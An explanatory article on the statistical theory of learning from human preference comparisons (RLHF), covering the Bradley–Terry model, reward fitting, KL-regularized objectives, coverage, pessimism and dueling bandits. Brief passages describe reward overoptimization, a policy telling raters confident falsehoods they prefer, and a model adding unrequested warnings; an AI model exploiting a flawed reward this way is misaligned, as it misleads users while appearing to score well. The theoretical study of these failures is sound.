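# Statistical theory of learning from human preference comparisons after ChatGPT

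## How does a language model learn from comparisons, and what do theorists try to prove about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The developer first fits a scoring rule, called the reward model, to those judgments, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way and released it in November 2022. From January 2023, learning theorists and statisticians studied mathematically how good a model one can get from a given number of noisy comparisons, and which training procedures fail even with many comparisons.

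Comparisons are attractive because people find them much easier to give than demonstrations, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports. A rater can judge an answer without being able to write a good one. Where a program can check the answer, developers may do without raters. The reinforcement-learning stage in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) relies only on automatic checks, since every training prompt has one. RLHF is therefore now one part of a model's later training, alongside imitation of good answers and learning from checkable tasks, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). It remains in use; for example, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data "used during reinforcement learning".

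### One prompt, two responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that its information may be out of date. The rater prefers the second answer.

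The standard pipeline for such data comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Theorists treat a language model as a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The model produced by supervised fine-tuning is the reference policy, π_ref.

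The next step was to train the reward model. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training raises that number for the Ramaphosa answer and lowers it for the Zuma answer.

The last step, policy optimization, used no raters. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely through small updates to the language model. After this training, the model should name Ramaphosa more often. It may also start adding warnings to answers about other subjects, because we can't tell from a single comparison whether the rater liked the correct name or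 the caution.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters are inconsistent. Those who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To learn from such data one needs an assumption about how choices arise, and nearly all of this literature starts from the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response a to a prompt has a hidden reward r(a), and a rater prefers a to b with probability

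P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each reward with an independent random error, drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and picks the response whose reward looks larger. If every pair had the same gap and raters chose independently, 72.6% agreement between raters would correspond to a gap of about 1.6. In this model, all disagreement is noise around one shared reward, which is a strong assumption when raters want different things.

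### Fitting the reward

Researchers usually fit the reward function by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the function that makes the observed choices most probable. Each comparison adds log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to the log-likelihood.

Theorists often simplify further and write the reward as a weighted sum, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ is a fixed list of d numbers, or features, that describes prompt x and response a, and θ holds the unknown weights. In practice the features come from the inner layers of a language model; Liu and colleagues give d = 4,096 for Meta's LLaMA 7B. The reward gap is θ·(φ(winner) − φ(loser)), so fitting θ is an ordinary logistic regression with the difference in features as the predictor.

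Suppose the only two features were whether an answer is correct and whether it has a warning. The answers in the South African pair differ in both, so the comparison gives information only about the sum of the two weights. However many pairs like this we collect, we can't estimate each weight separately without a different kind of pair, such as one in which both answers are correct but only one has a warning.

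The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* show that each comparison moves the estimate in proportion to the outcome minus the predicted probability. That difference is 0.05 for a win the model predicted at 95% and 0.73 for a win it predicted at 27%. The information in a comparison with win probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match, 0.045 when the rewards differ by 3 and about 0.00005 when they differ by 10. When one answer nearly always wins, comparisons therefore provide very little information about how much better it is. This is why the bounds in many theorems grow exponentially with the reward range R, the largest size that the hidden reward may take.

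Comparisons also leave the overall level of the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward of every response leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so every choice keeps its probability and no amount of data could detect the change. The same is true of adding a different constant for each prompt, as long as raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Researchers fix the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero, while Zeng and colleagues treat the reward of one reference response as known. The choice is harmless for training because a constant shifts the expected reward of every policy equally, so their ranking stays the same.

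### The objective

A policy that simply maximized the learned reward would seek out responses that the reward model scores too highly. True quality can then fall while the learned reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from π_ref. Training maximizes

(expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, and the coefficient β sets how heavily it is penalized. If the reward r is known, the best policy is exactly π_ref(a) multiplied by e^(r(a)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

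The choice of β strongly affects the optimal policy. Suppose π_ref gives the best response to a prompt a probability of 1/100, and every other response has a reward lower by 1. The optimal policy then gives the best response about 7% of the time when β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time when β = 0.1.

### One decision or many

The formulas above treat a whole response as a single choice. Decision theorists call this a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response) and collects one reward, and the next context does not depend on the last. Ouyang and colleagues described their training set-up as a "bandit environment", and most of the theory uses the same framing.

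A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Theorists can therefore model generation as a Markov decision process, in which the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far and each new token is an action. *From r to Q* (2024) and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) both build on this approach, and the second assigns rewards to individual tokens. *Back to Basics* (2024) makes the main argument for the simpler view, which treats the whole response as a single decision. It argues that this simplification loses nothing, because the result of adding a token is perfectly predictable and the reward model scores only the finished response.

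The drawback of this simplification is the number of actions. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. No one can estimate a separate reward for each, so theorists have to assume structure, either features as above or a limited class of policies, written Π.

### Where the comparisons come from

Data are offline when the learner receives a fixed set of comparisons, usually between responses drawn from π_ref, and cannot request more. They are online when people or other AI systems judge new responses from the current policy during training. InstructGPT was mostly offline because most of its comparisons came from the supervised models. Anthropic's researchers used online data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), updating reward models and policies about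 once a week with new human judgments.

Generating new responses is not enough to make the data online. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, the policy generates new responses throughout its RLHF stage, but an existing public reward model scores them all. The stage adds no new human judgments, so it does not correct errors in that reward model.

### What theorists measure

J(π) denotes the expected true reward of a policy π, averaged over prompts. The suboptimality of a learned policy is J of the best policy minus J of the learned one. In the example with β = 0.5, the policy that gives the best response 7% of the time has suboptimality 0.93. The KL penalty is used in training but is not part of this measure, so any true reward lost because of the penalty adds to the suboptimality.

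Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that is enough to learn, with high probability, a policy with suboptimality at most ε. For online learning, theorists more often bound the regret, which is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. Regret therefore includes losses during learning, while suboptimality measures only the final policy. A learner that loses 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds has a regret of 1,000. If regret grows no faster than the square root of T, the average loss per round approaches zero as T increases.

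Learning from offline data depends heavily on coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines the coverage coefficient C(π) as the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π. It equals 1 for π_ref. If π_ref gives the best response to a prompt with probability 1/100, the policy that always gives that response has C = 100, and only about 20 of 1,000 comparisons on that prompt would compare the best response with a different one. If π_ref never gives the best response, C for that policy is infinite. For offline reinforcement learning in general, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that in this case no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that generated the data.

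A probability of 1/100 is high for real text. If π_ref chooses each token of a particular 100-token response with probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Results that use features reduce this problem because they only require the data to vary in the relevant features, not to contain the exact response.

Some guarantees require the data to cover only the policy that the learned policy is compared with (single-policy coverage). Others require the data to cover every policy in Π, including bad ones (all-policy coverage). Suppose Π also contains a policy that always gives an odd response that π_ref produces with probability one in a million. The best policy still has C = 100, but the all-policy coefficient is now at least 1,000,000.

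A naive learner may pick the odd response by mistake, and pessimism is the principle that prevents this. Suppose the data place the reward of response A, relative to an ordinary answer, between 0.9 and 1.1, and that of the rarely seen response B between −0.5 and 3.5. A learner that compares midpoints picks B (1.5 against 1.0), while a pessimistic learner compares the lower ends and picks A (0.9 against −0.5). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this principle into an algorithm for RLHF. The algorithm collects all the weights θ that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons, values each policy under the weights least favourable to it, and chooses the policy with the highest such value.

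### What a guarantee says

Huang and colleagues show that their pessimistic method needs on the order of C(π)·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² comparisons to come within ε of a policy π, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and a factor exponential in R is omitted. Halving ε takes four times the data, and a hundredfold worse coverage takes a hundred times the data. Such formulas show how data requirements scale, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many comparisons a real model needs. If every setting of a network's weights counts as a policy, a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has log|Π| of up to about 78 billion, while InstructGPT's raters ranked responses to 33,000 prompts.

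Under a guarantee of this kind, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy earns nearly as much true reward as the comparison policy, on average over prompts like those in the data. The guarantee assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with one fixed and bounded reward, that the comparisons are independent draws, that the class Π contains a good enough policy, that the data cover the comparison policy, and that the computer finds the optimum the algorithm calls for. Because the guarantee concerns an average, it allows rare disasters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a suboptimality of 0.01 could still give the worst possible response to one prompt in a hundred. "True reward" here means only the hidden quantity that explains the raters' choices. If raters reliably prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth, the falsehood has the higher true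 reward, and a policy that tells it satisfies the guarantee.

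## What did theorists already know about comparisons before ChatGPT?

Most of the mathematics behind such guarantees is older than ChatGPT. Statisticians had spent decades estimating hidden scores from noisy comparisons. From 2009, computer scientists also studied algorithms that choose which comparisons to request, and by 2022 a few papers had extended the theory to sequences of actions.

### Estimating scores from a fixed set of pairs

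Louis Thurstone's 1927 model is like Bradley and Terry's but uses the cumulative normal curve instead of σ. The Plackett–Luce model, from work in 1959 and 1975, covers choices among more than two items. Item i wins with probability e^(r(i)) divided by the sum of e^(r(j)) over all items on offer. With two items, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. To model a full ranking, one picks the top item by this rule, removes it and repeats. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best comes first with probability 67%, and the rater produces the whole correct order with probability 49%.

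Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how accurately the scores can be estimated when the pairs are fixed in advance. The pairs form a graph, with items as points and a line between any two that raters compare. This graph must be connected, since otherwise the scores in separate pieces have no common scale. With d items and n comparisons, the total squared error of maximum likelihood is of order d²/n for the best graphs, and no other method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The best graphs include the star, in which raters compare every item with one central item. A path, in which they compare item 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on, has a worst-case error between d³/n and d⁴/n, because the estimated gap between the first and last items is a sum of d − 1 estimated gaps, whose errors accumulate. For 100 items, the path needs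 between 100 and 10,000 times as many comparisons as the star to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

If error is measured only on the gaps between items that raters compared, weighted by how often they compared them, it is of order d/n for every connected graph, whatever its shape. Theorems about RLHF use the same measure, with feature differences in place of pairs of items. Shah and colleagues also found that errors from numerical ratings scale with d and n in the same way as errors from comparisons, so one-bit answers increase the error by only a constant factor. The constants in their results depend on a bound on the scores, and without one the error has no limit. The reward range R plays the same role in RLHF.

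These results depend on the formula for choice probabilities. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) drops the formula and assumes only that items have a true order and that comparisons match it on average. A connected graph is then no longer enough. The star fails because how often each outer item beats the centre may not determine how the outer items rank against one another.

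An RLHF dataset is an extreme case because its comparison graph has at least one separate component per prompt. A comparison on one prompt gives information about another only through shared features, so the ranking results don't transfer directly.

### Choosing the comparisons: dueling bandits

A dueling bandit learner chooses which pairs to compare, rather than being given them as in the problems above, and is penalized for showing people bad options. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) posed the problem for search engines. Clicks are a poor measure of how good a list of results is, because people tend to click the top results regardless of relevance. But if the engine interleaves the results of two ranking methods, the clicks indicate which method the user prefers.

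In each round, the learner picks two options and observes which one a user prefers, but never a reward, so regret needs a new definition. For each of the two options, Yue and Joachims took the probability that the best option would beat it, minus 0.5, and defined the round's regret as the sum. If the best option would win 60% of the time against one and 70% against the other, the regret is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A round that compares the best option with itself has zero regret but gives the learner no information.

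Their algorithm compares its current ranking method with a random nearby variant and, if the variant wins, takes a small step towards it. They assumed a hidden concave utility and proved that regret over T rounds grows at most as T^(3/4). The upper limit on average regret per round therefore falls only tenfold when the number of rounds rises 10,000-fold.

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues did much better for a finite list of K options. Their learner compares a candidate with all remaining options in turn, discards options that are clearly worse, and replaces the candidate when something clearly beats it. If the best option beats the second best with probability 1/2 + ε, the expected regret is of order (K/ε)·log T, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The 1/ε arises because detecting a margin of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons,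 each of which adds about ε to the regret.

The proof assumes that the options have a consistent order and that win margins grow as options get further apart in that order. Later work assumed only a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Under this assumption, *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gave the first algorithm to match the best possible regret for large T, including the constant. If a single response has the highest reward, it is always the Condorcet winner under the Bradley–Terry model. In general, there may be no Condorcet winner, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) therefore measures regret against the option that beats the most others.

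### Turning comparisons into rewards

Algorithms for ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a numerical reward, can be reused to learn from comparisons. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, showed how to do this when the chance of winning is linear in the difference in utility. Their method, Doubler, compares a left option with a right option, in periods that double in length. In each period, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right option, and the left option is drawn from the right options played in the previous period. The left option's average utility u is therefore fixed within a period. If the right option has utility v, it wins with probability (1 + v − u)/2, so the win or loss is a noisy but unbiased estimate of v/2 plus a constant, and the algorithm can treat it as a reward.

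This reduction increases regret by at most a factor of log T when the ordinary algorithm's regret is a power of log T, and by only a constant factor when it is a power of T. Sparring, a simpler method that runs one bandit algorithm on each side of the comparison, did best in the experiments, but Ailon and colleagues could only conjecture a regret bound for it. Their main theorems also don't cover Bradley–Terry, because its win probability is not linear in the rewards. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) later extended the reduction to dueling bandits without the assumption of an underlying utility, which it calls "overly restrictive in practice".

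One reduction that fails treats each pair of options as a single action and a win for the first option as the reward. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that a learner using this reduction has regret that grows in proportion to T. The first option wins most often when the best policy is paired with the worst, so the learner keeps showing people the worst policy.

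### Comparing whole sequences of actions

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent takes H actions in a row, and a person compares two of the resulting sequences, or trajectories. This is harder than a dueling bandit because one bit of feedback covers many actions, and the agent may not know how its actions change the situation.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret guarantee. They assumed S possible states and A actions, a utility that adds up over steps, and win probabilities linear in the difference in utility. Their agent draws two plausible models of the world and the person's utility from its current beliefs, acts optimally under each, and updates its beliefs using the person's comparison of the two results. The regret over T steps is asymptotically of order S·√(2AT·log A),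 but the theorem gives no value of T above which this holds.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved the first guarantee for a finite amount of data in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. They started from the problem that comparing sampled trajectories can favor the policy with the lower expected reward. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected reward, yet a rater who never errs prefers the second policy's trajectory 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues proved that, with such raters, three policies can beat each other in a cycle. The same problem occurs with Bradley–Terry raters if rewards are large. If the rewards in the example are multiplied by 1,000, these raters' choices are almost noiseless, so the second policy still wins about 90% of the time.

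They therefore assumed that a policy with higher expected reward wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in reward. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and runs a dueling bandit at each state to choose the action there. It uses an artificial reward to reach rarely visited states. If win margins are also consistent with the order of the policies, it needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, against a lower bound of order SA/ε². For 5 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 250,000 comparisons before constants and logarithms. The bound is not useful for text, because every distinct beginning of a response is a state.

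In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) used a model closer to today's reward models. Each trajectory has d features and a score that is linear in them, and choice probabilities are logistic. The features may describe the whole trajectory, so the score need not break down into rewards for single steps. When the agent knows how its actions change the state, regret over T rounds is of order S·H·d·√T, up to logarithmic factors. They also bounded regret for unknown dynamics, but both bounds grow with the number of states.

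Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, removed that dependence. They assumed no hidden reward, only that the true dynamics and the true preference probabilities belong to known classes of functions, and that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. In each round their agent discards policies that some other policy clearly beats, then compares the two remaining policies about which it is most uncertain. Regret grows as √T, multiplied by measures of how complex the two classes are. When both classes are linear, this matches a lower bound except for logarithms and a factor of √H. The algorithm is computationally inefficient, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it has to search over policies that depend on the entire history.

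### Tools from neighbouring problems

The complexity measure in that last result is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. An input is unpredictable from earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ substantially on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each is unpredictable from those before it. For an arbitrary table of N values it is at least N, because knowing one entry reveals nothing about the others. For linear functions of d features it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, however many inputs there are.

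For logistic preferences, Chen and colleagues' bound on this dimension also includes the squared ratio of the steepest to the flattest slope of σ. This factor is about 31 if reward gaps reach 3, and about 30 million if they reach 10. Using general function classes therefore does not remove the exponential dependence on R.

The same difficulty had come up in logistic bandits, where a learner picks an action with features x and succeeds with probability σ(θ·x). Earlier regret bounds multiplied √T by a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the decision set. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, confined that constant to a term that matters less as T grows. Their algorithm requires solving a non-convex optimization problem, a step that *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) avoids.

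If x is the difference in features between two responses, a "success" in a logistic bandit is a win for the first response. The confidence sets from logistic bandits, which are regions that contain the true θ with high probability, therefore apply directly to comparisons. Pacchiano and colleagues took theirs from Faury and colleagues, in a form whose width is still proportional to the exponential constant. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted reward and credit both papers for the bound. The regret bounds do not carry over in the same way, because a logistic bandit algorithm is designed to maximize successes and would match the best response against the worst.

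Pessimism came from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has a fixed log of actions and rewards. Zhu and colleagues cite several earlier works on it, among them *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) and a 2021 paper by Rashidinejad and colleagues. The core of the argument is short. Let L(π) be a lower estimate of each policy's true value J(π), and let the learner choose the policy π̂ with the highest L. For any other policy π,

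J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

The first step holds because L never exceeds J, and the second because π̂ has the highest L. The loss is therefore at most the uncertainty about π alone, even if the data contain little information about bad policies. Guarantees that require only single-policy coverage come from this bound.

### What matched and what did not

A theorist who met RLHF in early 2023 could recognise most of its parts, whatever role that familiarity played in the surge of papers.

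| Part of RLHF | Existing object | What differs in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Context in a contextual bandit | Most prompts never recur |
| Response | Action, or arm | There are too many to try each one |
| Choice between two responses | Duel with Bradley–Terry probabilities | Raters may want different things |
| Ranking of several responses | Plackett–Luce model | InstructGPT's developers split rankings into pairs |
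| Fitting the reward model | Maximum likelihood for logistic choices | A neural network supplies the features |
| Fixed set of comparisons | Comparison graph; log in offline reinforcement learning | The data contain no numerical rewards |
| Caution about poorly tested responses | Confidence sets and pessimism | The sets must cover comparisons, not rewards |
| New human judgments during training | Dueling bandit | Judgments arrive in large batches |
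| Generating a response token by token | Trajectory in preference-based reinforcement learning | The result of each action is certain |

Earlier theory had no ready counterpart to RLHF's strong reference policy. The algorithms of Yue and colleagues and Xu and colleagues start from a random option or policy, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already answers most prompts sensibly. The closest counterpart is an intermediate step in the proof by Novoseller and colleagues, where the regret bound is smaller if the agent starts with a good idea of which policy is best. Their final theorem replaces the agent's initial uncertainty with its largest possible value, so the final bound no longer improves with a better starting point.

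Existing theory also fitted long responses badly. Preference-based reinforcement learning developed around robots and games, and much of it deals with learning what actions do, which is already known for a language model. For the vast number of possible responses, it offered only bounds that grow with the number of states, or algorithms requiring searches that no computer could carry out at this scale.

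In all the dueling and reinforcement-learning results above, the objective is reward or win probability with no KL penalty, so the ideal learner always gives the best response. When the objective includes the penalty, the ideal policy still gives poor responses some of the time.

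## How many comparisons are needed to learn a reward and act on it safely within the data?

Zhu and colleagues gave the first guarantees for RLHF from a fixed dataset in January 2023. They proved that maximum likelihood learns the reward accurately on the kinds of pairs that raters compared. However, a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward can keep failing however large the dataset grows. They proved that using a pessimistic estimate of the reward fixes this.

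### What the comparisons determine

In their setting the reward is θ·φ(x, a), with d known features and unknown weights θ. Features and weights have bounded length, so no two responses differ in reward by more than some R. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. After n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−R) + e^R)

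and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. (The published lemma has half the largest gap in place of R, but its proof uses the whole gap.)

The square of the norm on the left is the average squared error in the predicted reward gap over the n pairs that raters compared. A small value means that the fitted reward predicts gaps well on pairs like those in the data, but it doesn't limit errors in directions that no comparison tested. If every pair differs in both correctness and warnings, as in the South African example, an estimate that overweights correctness by 10 and underweights warnings by 10 has zero error in this norm, although its predictions for other pairs could be badly wrong.

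The proof bounds the error in the estimate of θ by dividing noise by curvature. The noise comes from randomness in the raters' choices, which gives the log-likelihood a slope of order √(d/n) at the true θ. The curvature of the log-likelihood limits how far this slope can move the maximum, and it is at least γ in every direction covered by the data. Here γ is p(1 − p) for a pair with the largest possible reward gap, which is the information in the least informative comparison.

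The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows as 1/γ², which is about 26 at R = 1, 490 at R = 3 and 22,600 at R = 5, where the best response would beat the worst 99.3% of the time. This overstates the number needed, because it treats every comparison as being as uninformative as the most lopsided pair and as noisy as an even match, although lopsided pairs produce little noise. For large n, Zhu and colleagues' own formula for the variance of θ̂ implies a factor of 1/γ even if every pair has the largest gap. At R = 5 that factor is 150 rather than 22,600, but it still grows exponentially in R.

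### Four responses on which the greedy policy fails

A greedy policy picks the response with the highest fitted reward. To show how it can fail, Zhu and colleagues built a problem with one prompt, four responses and three features. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Estimated weights must sum to zero and have length at most 2.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after an upset (large n) |
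|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so comparing them determines its weight well, but all the information about the first weight comes from the single comparison of B with C. B's true reward is 1 lower than C's, but under the Bradley–Terry model B still wins with probability 27%. If it does, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is as large as the limits allow, about 1.4 instead of −1. The greedy policy then chooses A, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of D.

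More comparisons of A with B do not make this upset less likely, so for large n the expected suboptimality stays near 0.27. The proof uses rounder numbers, 0.26 × 0.5 × 1, and the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. Meanwhile, the estimation error shrinks as the error bound guarantees. An error of 2.4 in the first weight affects only one comparison in n, so at n = 1,000 it adds about 0.07 to the error in the data's norm. Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each sample size, and also found that the estimate converged while the greedy policy stayed bad.

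The example works because the dataset becomes more lopsided as it grows. If B and C made up even 1% of the comparisons at every n, the first weight would converge too, and the greedy policy would eventually choose D. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens in online learning. The KL penalty keeps each new policy within a constant factor of π_ref on every response that π_ref can produce, so the greedy learner keeps testing all of them and its total regret stays bounded however long it runs. The constant factor, however, is exponential in the reward bound divided by β. The four-action example is best read as a warning about responses that are almost absent from the data, and a language model has a great many of these.

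### The pessimistic algorithm

Pessimistic maximum likelihood uses the same estimate θ̂ and changes only how the policy acts on it. Let φ̄(π) be the average features of the responses that π gives. The plausible weights are those within a radius f of θ̂, where f is the error bound above. For linear rewards, the value of a policy under the worst of them has a simple formula:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f·‖φ̄(π) − v‖*.

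The first term is the fitted reward. The second is a penalty whose starred norm is large when φ̄(π) − v points in a direction the comparisons rarely covered. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest Ĵ.

The penalty includes a reference vector v because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second weight but none about the first. With v = 0, the penalty on both responses would therefore be enormous, although the first weight has no effect on which is better. Setting v to the features of either response removes the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

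In the four-action example, the penalty on D depends on the second weight, so it shrinks as 1/√n. The penalty on A depends on the single comparison of B with C, so it stays about the same as n grows. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses C, losing 0.1 in reward, until the data show that D is better. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's suboptimality is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

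The general theorem bounds the suboptimality by

C·Λ·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where Λ is the starred norm for the best policy. This is single-policy coverage, measured in features. In the example Λ is about 1 for D, while the same quantity for A is about √n.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than order Λ√(d/n) on every problem with coverage Λ. Their hard cases have d/3 prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, one response is either slightly better or slightly worse than a well-tested rival, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve it. The learner needs about 1/Δ² of these comparisons to detect a difference Δ, but has only about n/(dΛ²) per prompt, up to a constant. It therefore cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about Λ√(d/n), and it guesses wrong on a constant share of prompts.

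The upper and lower bounds match in n, d and Λ but not in R. The hard cases behind the lower bound have tiny rewards, so it leaves open whether a factor exponential in R is necessary. Even without that factor, dΛ²/ε² is about 1.6 million comparisons before constants, using the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, Λ = 2 and a target suboptimality of ε = 0.1. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions, which would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

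Zhu and colleagues suggested approximations for neural networks and interpreted InstructGPT's KL penalty as a rough form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues later argued for adding a χ² penalty, which punishes large departures from π_ref much more heavily than the KL penalty does.

### Rankings of several responses

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs. One can instead maximize the probability of the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model. Zhu and colleagues showed that both estimates converge to the true weights. The pairwise estimate converges because under Plackett–Luce each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley–Terry model.

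The finite-sample bounds wrongly favor splitting each ranking into pairs over using the full likelihood. For rankings of K responses, the bound on the number of rankings needed has an extra factor of K⁴ with the full likelihood, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose proof. As n grows, the full likelihood has the smaller variance, because splitting treats dependent pairs from one ranking as independent. For example, if a rater puts A above B and B above C, the result for A and C adds no information. In simulations with three random features, the full likelihood had the lower error for both K = 4 and K = 9, and its advantage was larger at K = 9.

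The loss from splitting is modest. If all nine responses have equal reward, the two variance formulas imply that splitting needs about 14% more rankings for the same accuracy, or about 7% more with four responses. Treating the pairs as independent is a more serious mistake. In the same calculation, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much information as about 11 independent comparisons when split, and about 12 under the full likelihood. The 1.2 million pairs above would then be equivalent to fewer than 400,000 independent comparisons.

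### Rewards that are not linear

In practice developers train the whole reward network, so its features change during training. When Zhu and colleagues allowed the reward to be a curved function of θ, their error bound gained a term that does not shrink as n grows. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by defining the confidence set through the likelihood itself. A reward function from a given class counts as plausible if its log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed margin of the best one. Their algorithm then chooses the policy π that maximizes

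the minimum, over plausible r, of (average r under π − average r under μ),

where μ is a reference distribution of responses. The number of comparisons needed is of order C²·log N/(γ²ε²). Here log N measures the size of the reward class, and is about d for linear rewards. The coefficient C compares two errors: that in the predicted gap between the target policy and μ, and the typical error on pairs in the data. For linear rewards it is no larger than Λ, so the theorem recovers Zhu and colleagues' result apart from logarithms.

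This construction also ensures that, with probability 1 − δ, the learned policy is no worse on average than μ, the distribution that produced the data. Copying μ has an advantage of zero under every plausible reward, so the chosen policy has a worst-case advantage of at least zero. The probability 1 − δ is the chance that the true reward is among the plausible ones.

The guarantee is necessarily relative. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, so a requirement such as "average safety reward above 2" has no meaning from comparisons alone. A requirement to improve on a baseline by 2 is still meaningful.

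Zhan and colleagues also showed that when raters compare whole trajectories, good coverage of single steps is not enough. In some problems, every method keeps a constant error however many comparisons it has, even if the reward is a sum over steps. This happens because raters never reveal which step earned the reward. Good coverage of single steps can also leave long responses poorly covered. If no step is more than twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, a 100-step response can still be up to 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely.

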